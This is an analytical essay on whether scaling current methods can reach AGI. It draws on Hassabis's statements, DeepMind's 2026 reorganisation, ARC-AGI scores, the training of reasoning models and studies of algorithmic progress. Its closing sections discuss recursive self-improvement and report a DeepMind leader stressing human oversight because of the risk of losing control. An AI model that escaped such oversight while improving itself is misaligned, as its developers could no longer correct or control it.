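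A company that thought scaling had a 95 per cent chance of being enough should be willing to spend more on it than one that gave it 50 per cent, but the size of the spending also depends on how much the computers earn in the meantime. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue was $30.7 billion, up 103 per cent from a year earlier, and its operating income more than tripled. According to SiliconANGLE, Ashkenazi said in July that Alphabet still could not meet demand. Data centres that make money from cloud customers are a reasonable investment even for a company with no opinion about AGI.

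Hassabis did not set Alphabet's budget either. Pichai and Ashkenazi present it to investors, so the total is better evidence of what they expect customers to buy than of what Hassabis believes about intelligence. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who favours large budgets, guessed in a 2025 interview with Kantrowitz and Hassabis that better algorithms would contribute more than additional computing. He compared AI to simulations of gravity among many bodies, where he said better algorithms had increased speed more than better chips had.

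### Commercial interests

Google's commercial interests could affect what Hassabis says about scaling and breakthroughs. Alphabet's spending worries investors. In the third quarter of 2026 its capital spending was 121 per cent of the cash its business generated, and it raised $28.7 billion in debt and $12.4 billion by issuing shares. Its share price fell after the results came out. It would have been awkward for the head of its AI laboratory to say publicly that larger models no longer repaid their cost.

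Stressing breakthroughs also makes Google DeepMind look good, because it is famous for them. In December 2025 Hassabis said he liked it when "the terrain gets harder", because success then depends on science as well as engineering, which he thought his laboratory excelled at.

None of this makes his claim false. He believed that AI needed new ideas long before he had a language model to sell, and his view has stayed roughly the same since at least early 2024, even as Google's competitive position changed. Google had only just caught up with OpenAI in February 2024, was near the front with Gemini 3 in late 2025, and was on the defensive again by the spring of 2026. If he had been adjusting the claim to suit the company, he would have had reason to play down scaling when Google was behind and praise it when Google was ahead.

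His argument for backing his own laboratory has weakened, though. He bases it on the share of past breakthroughs that came from Google and DeepMind, and several of the people responsible have left. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer and co-led Gemini, moved to OpenAI in June 2026. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, announced the same week that he was going to Anthropic.

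### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Alphabet announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind and become its chairman, as well as Alphabet's chief scientist, a new post. He would have few direct reports, work on research and strategy for the effects of AGI on society, and spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also leads. In a memo to staff, he said he was making the change because AGI was close.

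Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and the development of Gemini. He joined DeepMind in 2012, two years before Google bought it. His title is senior vice president, not chief executive, and he reports to Pichai, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat left on the same day to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean and Vinyals had helped lead Gemini. Vinyals and Le had written a 2014 paper with Ilya Sutskever, later of OpenAI, that Reuters credits with establishing the idea of pre-training on ever more data. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power. Dean said that working outside a public company would give the team more freedom to make decisions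 that were not purely financial.

The evidence doesn't show that these changes were a verdict on scaling. Alphabet did not explain why they happened together. Google's immediate problem was execution, since its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed a planned June launch and was still unreleased. Those who left included people who had built their careers on large models and people known for inventing new methods, and often they were the same people. The reorganisation matters more for how to read Hassabis's later interviews, because since August he has been describing his own expectations while somebody else decides what goes into Gemini.

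### Kavukcuoglu on scale and new ideas

Kavukcuoglu describes a strategy much like his predecessor's, without the talk of missing breakthroughs. In an interview that Google published after he took over, he said the basic steps of building a model had changed much less than the problems it could solve. Google still relied on deep learning, pre-training and reinforcement learning, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*. But Gemini now had to act on a person's behalf, work out what the person wanted and cope with ambiguous instructions. He said his team had learned most about this from teaching the model to do software engineering.

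He also credited new ideas. Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 included "architectural improvements" and work that went back a year or more. That timing would fit the promising ideas that Hassabis mentioned to Kantrowitz in May 2025 and hoped to bring into Gemini. Outsiders can't tell whether any of them is a breakthrough in Hassabis's sense, because Kavukcuoglu declined to discuss the architecture. From his account of the basic methods, the new ideas sound more like the steady innovation that Hassabis counts as part of scaling.

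In a November interview with the *Financial Times*, he said that AGI was still the laboratory's guiding ambition, that "being at the frontier is priority zero", and that Google's advantages were its research, infrastructure and custom chips. Business Standard and Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reported the interview. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he did not say how much AI systems that help build their successors had contributed to Gemini's recent gains.

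He singled out Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on 18 November, and described it as a balance between performance and cost. He said it had brought record daily use of the Gemini app and of Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A company with a billion users has to consider the cost of each answer, so it has more reason to be proudest of such a compromise than a laboratory that expected size alone to produce AGI would.

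## Does the evidence show that scaling is enough?

Hassabis gives known methods roughly even odds of reaching AGI. Few other prominent researchers are as undecided, and several of them run companies that depend on a firm answer.

### What other researchers expect

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of scaling. He and Hassabis discussed the subject at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's automated transcript, Amodei described an exponential relationship between the compute that goes into a model and its cognitive ability. A year earlier he had forecast that by 2026 or 2027 a model would do everything a person can, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. He still thought that would not be far off.

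In addition to scaling, he was relying on models that are good at programming and AI research to help build their successors, which he expected to speed up each generation. Some of Anthropic's engineers had told him that they no longer wrote code and only edited what the model wrote. He guessed that models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. He said chip manufacturing and training time would not speed up in the same way, but he found it very hard to see the process taking longer than a few years.

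A month later, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that he still held a view he had written down in 2017, that compute, data, training time and an objective that scales matter much more than clever techniques. On this view, a developer who adds reinforcement learning to pre-training is still scaling. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry".

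Hassabis told the Davos audience that there "may be one or two missing ingredients". He agreed that coding and mathematics were easier to automate, partly because people can verify the results, but said again that the natural sciences need experiments and that coming up with the question is difficult.

In May 2022 Hassabis's own laboratory, DeepMind, announced Gato, a single transformer that could play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. Nando de Freitas, then a research director there, wrote on Twitter that the game was over and that it was "all about scale now". But his list of remaining work included smarter memory and innovative data as well as bigger, faster models. Hassabis counts better memory among the possible breakthroughs, so the two men may have disagreed more about what to call the remaining work than about what it was.

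Ilya Sutskever helped to start the scaling era at OpenAI but has since turned away from it. He told Patel in November 2025 that the field had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to an "age of research", this time with big computers. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, and said that they generalise much worse than people. Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with far less compute than Google, so he benefits if investors believe that ideas matter more than budgets.

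Yann LeCun goes further, calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). He left Meta to found a company that develops world models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks need to work with explicit symbols and rules. He wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, but GPT-4 and the reasoning models came later, so his claim was at least premature. In September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

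In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Most of the 475 participants were academics, who rarely train large models. The answers also depend on what respondents counted as a current approach, since pre-training alone is much less likely to produce AGI than pre-training with reinforcement learning and tools.

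*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report on the step from AGI to superintelligence (ASI), says there is "relatively broad consensus" that today's full recipe is not enough for human-level AGI. That recipe is a transformer pre-trained on human text, with several stages of further training, extra thinking time, tools, and parameters that stay fixed during use. The report cites no survey for this consensus, and Amodei would presumably disagree. But its standard for AGI is the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, far below Hassabis's, so researchers at his own laboratory expect today's recipe to miss even the easier target.

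### The ARC-AGI scores

ARC-AGI is a useful check on these opinions because it has been in use since before GPT-3 and is designed to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. François Chollet, then at Google, published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to drop every shape to the bottom and paint the largest one red. The solver then sees a new first grid and must produce the matching second grid exactly. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles helps little.

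If pre-trained models became more general just by getting larger, their scores on the ARC Prize Foundation's test should have climbed steadily. The foundation reported the scores.

| Date | System | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% |
| December 2024 | o3, preview version | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute |
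| Early 2025 | GPT-4.5 | ARC-AGI-1 | About 10% |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | ARC-AGI-2 | About 3% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% |

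The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is the most informative. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, but OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length, and it solved about a tenth of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Two months earlier, the preview of o3, a reasoning model, had solved three-quarters of them. Chollet said that more compute on GPT-4 could not have produced this result, though he can't have tested that. OpenAI had also trained the preview on some of the public puzzles. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did considerably worse than the preview, but still several times better than GPT-4.5.

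The second version, from March 2025, has harder puzzles that often require the solver to combine several rules. Released reasoning models scored near zero at first, but by mid-2026 the best systems had nearly reached the maximum score. During that time, no laboratory announced a new idea as important as the transformer. The laboratories trained their models with more reinforcement learning and let them think for longer, and Deep Think also compares several lines of reasoning.

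The third version replaced the grid puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to learn the controls and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system scored half a per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Scores rose quickly again, though how far depends on the harness, the software that runs the model during the test, shows it each new screen and selects what information to carry forward. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other companies' models. A harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context produced a higher score.

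That gap of 37 points is a problem for both camps, because the same model produced both scores on the same day. The better harness did not make the network larger, and context management is hardly a breakthrough on the level of AlphaGo. It is closer to the note-taking software that already gives assistants a sort of memory. If ordinary engineering like this can supply much of what looks like a missing ability, known methods are more likely to be enough than Hassabis's even odds imply. However, a game takes far less time than the months over which he wants a system to learn, and ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

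Laboratories don't publish how much compute they used for these models or what they changed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the recent gains came from scale and how much from new ideas. The earlier scores are easier to interpret. Four years of larger pre-training raised scores by about five points, and a change of training method raised them by about seventy. Models then quickly reached high scores on two harder versions of the test without another publicly known change of method. Hassabis would expect this pattern from a breakthrough followed by scaling, provided that reasoning models count as a breakthrough.

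### Were reasoning models a new idea?

OpenAI has not published its recipe. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, described a similar method in January 2025 with its model R1. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The developer takes a pre-trained model and gives it a problem with a known answer, such as a competition question in mathematics.
2. The model writes several attempts, each with its intermediate steps.
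3. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, then subtracts the average reward of the group.
4. Training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more probable and those in the other attempts less probable.

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts for 0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. Nobody marks the intermediate steps, but if attempts in which the model checks its arithmetic succeed more often, checking becomes more common. DeepSeek applied this kind of reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and the model's score on a hard American mathematics contest rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent.

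This looks like a new idea because the objective has changed. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what a person wrote next, and most people do not write down their false starts. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever leads to a correct answer, so the model can learn methods that rarely appear in its pre-training text. Developers can also use compute in a new way, since a trained model can get better answers by thinking for longer.

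Reasoning models can be seen as a form of scaling. They combine two existing methods, pre-training and reinforcement learning, and after the first success, much of the progress came from doing more of the same. *From AGI to ASI* reports that later stages of training have begun to use more compute than pre-training. The test version of o3 needed 172 times the compute to gain its last 12 points, a return as poor as those in the scaling laws.

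The method also needed scale to work. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct attempt only if the model sometimes makes one. If a small model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 tries, the chance that any of 16 attempts succeeds is about 0.16 per cent, and the model has almost nothing to learn from. If a larger model solves it once in 20 tries, the chance is 56 per cent. A researcher who tried the method on a model of 2019 size could reasonably have concluded that it didn't work.

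The evidence conflicts on whether a larger pre-trained model could have matched reasoning models affordably. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A tenfold increase is one generation of models, which a large laboratory can afford, so by this measure reasoning models were an efficiency gain. On ARC-AGI, though, a much larger pre-trained model scored far below o3. Epoch AI's estimate presumably averages over many tests, including some that mostly measure knowledge, which could hide a large gain on the unfamiliar problems that matter most for AGI.

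Reasoning models are best understood as a combination of existing ideas that became valuable only once models reached a certain size. Hassabis could reasonably have counted them as a breakthrough, as he does AlphaGo. People who expected GPT-3's method alone to reach AGI were probably wrong, at least for any budget they could have raised. But reasoning models don't refute Amodei's broader version of scaling, which always allowed for a new training objective.

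### Separating compute from ideas

Epoch AI has also tried to measure how much ideas have contributed across the whole field. Its researchers analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a given result by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The compute used for training grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. Measured in powers of ten, that puts the contribution of ideas at a bit over a third of the total improvement.

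Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find which ideas had produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They define the gain from a new algorithm as a function of compute, f(C), so a result that takes the old algorithm compute C takes the new one C / f(C). Earlier estimates had mostly treated f as constant. If f grows with C, an algorithm can improve efficiency only slightly in a small experiment but greatly in a large training run.

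"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" reports experiments to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The researchers changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the method for adjusting the parameters or for encoding each token's position in the text. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the move to the transformer itself, made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with estimates from other studies for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain at small scale stayed under 100-fold.

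They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before 2017 and that read text one step at a time. Both improved as a power of compute, but the transformer improved faster. To match the transformer at a fairly high level of error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and at a lower level it needed 29 times as much. When they extended the two curves to 2023 compute budgets, they found that the LSTM would need 352 times as much. The Chinchilla rule, Hoffmann and colleagues' better way of dividing compute between model size and training text, added another factor of 3.7 and also mattered more at large scale.

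The table combines these results with the growth in compute. The shares are a simple calculation in powers of ten, not the researchers' own.

| Source of improvement, about 2012 to 2023 | Factor | Powers of ten | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | 10,000,000 | 7.0 | 66% |
| The transformer and the Chinchilla rule | about 1,300 | 3.1 | 30% |
| All the other ideas included | 2.6 | 0.4 | 4% |

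Two ideas account for 88 per cent of the algorithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, and the transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent. This strongly supports Hassabis's view that a few large ideas matter much more to progress than a steady stream of small ones. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures. But most of the value of those two ideas came from the compute that developers put into them, so a laboratory with a 2012 budget would have gained little from the transformer.

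The study's weak point is its extrapolation. Its largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended their curves to budgets about a million times larger than the smallest runs in the fit. Few people have tuned LSTMs carefully at large scale, so a better-tuned one might narrow the gap. The two ideas still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers changed the difference between the curves by 25 per cent in either direction. The study's total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than Epoch's, and better data or many small improvements might explain the difference. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

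*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) discusses the same problem with a different measure. It plots capability against the logarithm of training compute, which gives roughly a straight line, and assumes that new algorithms raise the whole line by the same amount. If they make the line steeper instead, a better algorithm adds more capability when a developer uses more compute, so any estimate of how fast algorithms are improving has to specify the amount of compute.

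*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple formula for an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising A to 1,000 doesn't change this, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 instead increases capability to 10,000. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies capability by only ten instead of a hundred, until the algorithms improve as well. If capability works this way, there is no single answer to how much of it is due to scale, because each input limits what the other can do.

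The same work offers another explanation for Gundlach's finding. Compute has been growing rapidly, so researchers have looked for algorithms that exploit it. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have found algorithms that worked well at that scale. In that case, limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress less than the history suggests.

All these studies measure how much compute a model needs to reach a level of performance that an older method could in principle also have reached. They can't measure the value of an idea that supplies an ability the older method lacks no matter how much compute it uses, which is how Hassabis describes continual learning. Gundlach and colleagues accept a version of this limit, noting that some methods make a model more useful without making its pre-training more efficient. The studies are therefore good evidence that ideas and scale have depended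 on each other, but they provide very little evidence about whether another large idea is necessary.

### What DeepMind's researchers expect from known methods

*From AGI to ASI* says that simply scaling up pre-training is "not sufficient for ASI or AGI". But it distinguishes two kinds of improvement that Hassabis tends to group together. "Evolutions" extend the current approach, and large groups of researchers are already working on them with the biggest models. These evolutions include continual learning, working memory, practically unlimited context and reliable decision-making, and the report says some of them will be necessary for AGI. "Paradigm shifts" are more drastic changes, such as a completely new architecture, or pre-training by reinforcement learning instead of on text.

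Most of the abilities on Hassabis's list are therefore evolutions by his own laboratory's account. According to the report, today's methods could develop fairly smoothly into AGI as developers add components, which partly explains his even odds.

The report also gives a theoretical reason to think known methods could go a long way. Researchers have defined an ideal agent, AIXI, which does as well as possible on average across every task that a computer could pose. Nobody can build it, because it requires an endless calculation. But its predictor can in principle do most of what the agent does, and pre-training a network on vast amounts of varied text looks like a limited approximation of that predictor, one that improves with scale. The theory then adds explicit planning to make a complete agent, and Hassabis wants to add planning to Gemini. The report calls these arguments neither complete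 nor conclusive, and warns that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing compute for modest gains.

The report's counterargument is the "abstraction barrier". Current models learn from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force or cause, and they may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. The report describes a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. It argues that such a model is highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or a theory of gravity to build on. This is a harder version of Hassabis's Einstein test, which lets the system start from the physics of 1910. Nobody has run either experiment, and no body of pre-Newtonian text that large exists, so the barrier remains a hypothesis.

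### Whether AI systems could find the missing ideas

A scaled-up AI system might make the missing breakthrough itself. Hassabis would then have been right that AGI needed another idea, but a laboratory that had only scaled its systems would still have reached AGI. He and Amodei differed mainly over this possibility at Davos. Amodei based his shorter forecast on how fast he expected AI systems to take over coding and research. Hassabis said it was unknown whether AI systems could develop better AI entirely without people.

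Hassabis added that closing the self-improvement loop might require AGI itself in some domains. If AI research were one of them, the loop could not supply the ideas that AGI needs, because it would start working only after somebody had found them. But he was referring to domains where answers are messy or slow to check, including robotics, and he said he could definitely see self-improvement working in coding and mathematics. Much AI research consists of coding, mathematics and experiments that run on a computer, so the loop could plausibly close for AI research before it closes for biology.

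In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Google DeepMind research scientist Genewein (2026) sets out four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling, new paradigms, coordination among many AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. Because the essay is about what happens after AGI, it bears only indirectly on whether scaling can get there. According to a Russian summary, *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Genewein thinks that running human-level systems faster and in greater numbers might be enough for some forms of superintelligence, although scaling doesn't guarantee every necessary ability. He also reports that researchers disagree about whether existing architectures can overcome their weaknesses in continual learning, world models and inventing new concepts. DeepMind's November essay leaves that question open, as Hassabis does.

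The essay's projections rely heavily on the growth that Gundlach and colleagues question. Genewein estimates that chips have delivered about 1.5 times more computation per dollar each year and that training algorithms have become three to six times more efficient each year. On that basis, an intellectual task that takes a billion dollars of computing today might cost $1,000 in ten years, which requires about a fourfold improvement every year. With the 2.1-fold yearly gain in algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for 2012 to 2023, the combined improvement would be about 3.15-fold and the task would cost roughly $10,000. Even that assumes budgets keep growing, because most of the reconstructed gain depended on larger training runs.

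The same dependence on compute would limit an automated researcher. Under the formula from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a much better algorithm has no effect until a company has the compute to use it. Gundlach and colleagues add that such an algorithm may look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even worse than the existing one. An AI system would therefore have to run large tests to recognise it, as Hassabis says his own researchers do. Ten thousand automated researchers sharing one data centre could produce many more ideas than they could test.

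*From AGI to ASI* presents a more hopeful view of the cognitive part of research. It cites an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, because the easy discoveries come first. Training that many people takes years, but a company with AI researchers could increase their number 18-fold in a little over a year if effective compute grew tenfold annually. The report applies this argument only to cognitive work, not to experiments.

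Self-improvement also needs a way of measuring improvement. If a company can't reliably tell whether a new model is more intelligent, the process may stall or drift in the wrong direction, according to Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, which summarises Genewein's essay. AI systems can keep optimising a program's speed for as long as somebody is willing to pay for the computing, because running time is easy to measure. There is no comparable measure of whether a model has become better at choosing research questions.

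The abstraction barrier may matter less for AI research than it appears to, because a breakthrough there would not have to involve a concept as new as force or curved space-time. AlphaGo and reasoning models both combined existing techniques. If the next breakthrough is a similar combination, an AI system that knows the whole literature and can test thousands of combinations might find it without passing the Einstein test.

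### How far AI research is automated

The public evidence shows that AI systems are speeding up research while people remain in charge. Axios reported in May 2026 that Hassabis expected "clear gains" in the speed of research from recursive self-improvement, and that all the leading laboratories were focused on it. By November his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had credited recursive self-improvement with Gemini's recent leap. He insisted on human oversight, however, and Business Standard reports that he cited the risk of losing control.

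Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that Kavukcuoglu also credited bets Google DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier, and denied that there had been one sudden change. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, a member of Google DeepMind's technical staff, described Gemini 4 as the laboratory's largest and most ambitious pre-training run, according to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. So Gemini 4 had more compute, new ideas and AI assistance all at once. Outsiders can't tell from its success which of them mattered, and each camp can cite it as evidence.

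AlphaEvolve provides one of the few published figures on AI speeding up AI development. Google says the system sped up a piece of the matrix arithmetic used to train Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by about 1 per cent. If that means the piece ran at 1.23 times its old speed, it had taken up only about 5 per cent of training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that. A self-improvement loop made of such gains would need many of them, across every part of the process, before it looked like an intelligence explosion.

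Xataka says that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. This measures who writes the code, so it could reach 100 per cent while researchers still decided what to build. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, published in November 2026, says that Anthropic is handing a growing share of its development work to AI agents, but that no company has yet had an AI system develop its successor without people.

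None of these accounts describes an AI system that found an idea on the scale of the transformer or reasoning models. They are also company statements, mostly from people with models to sell. A laboratory that had such a result might keep it secret for a while. The strongest public evidence for automated discovery comes from mathematics and from programs like AlphaEvolve, where a computer can check the answer. Continual learning is harder to score because it takes months to see whether a system has kept what it learned and put it to good use.
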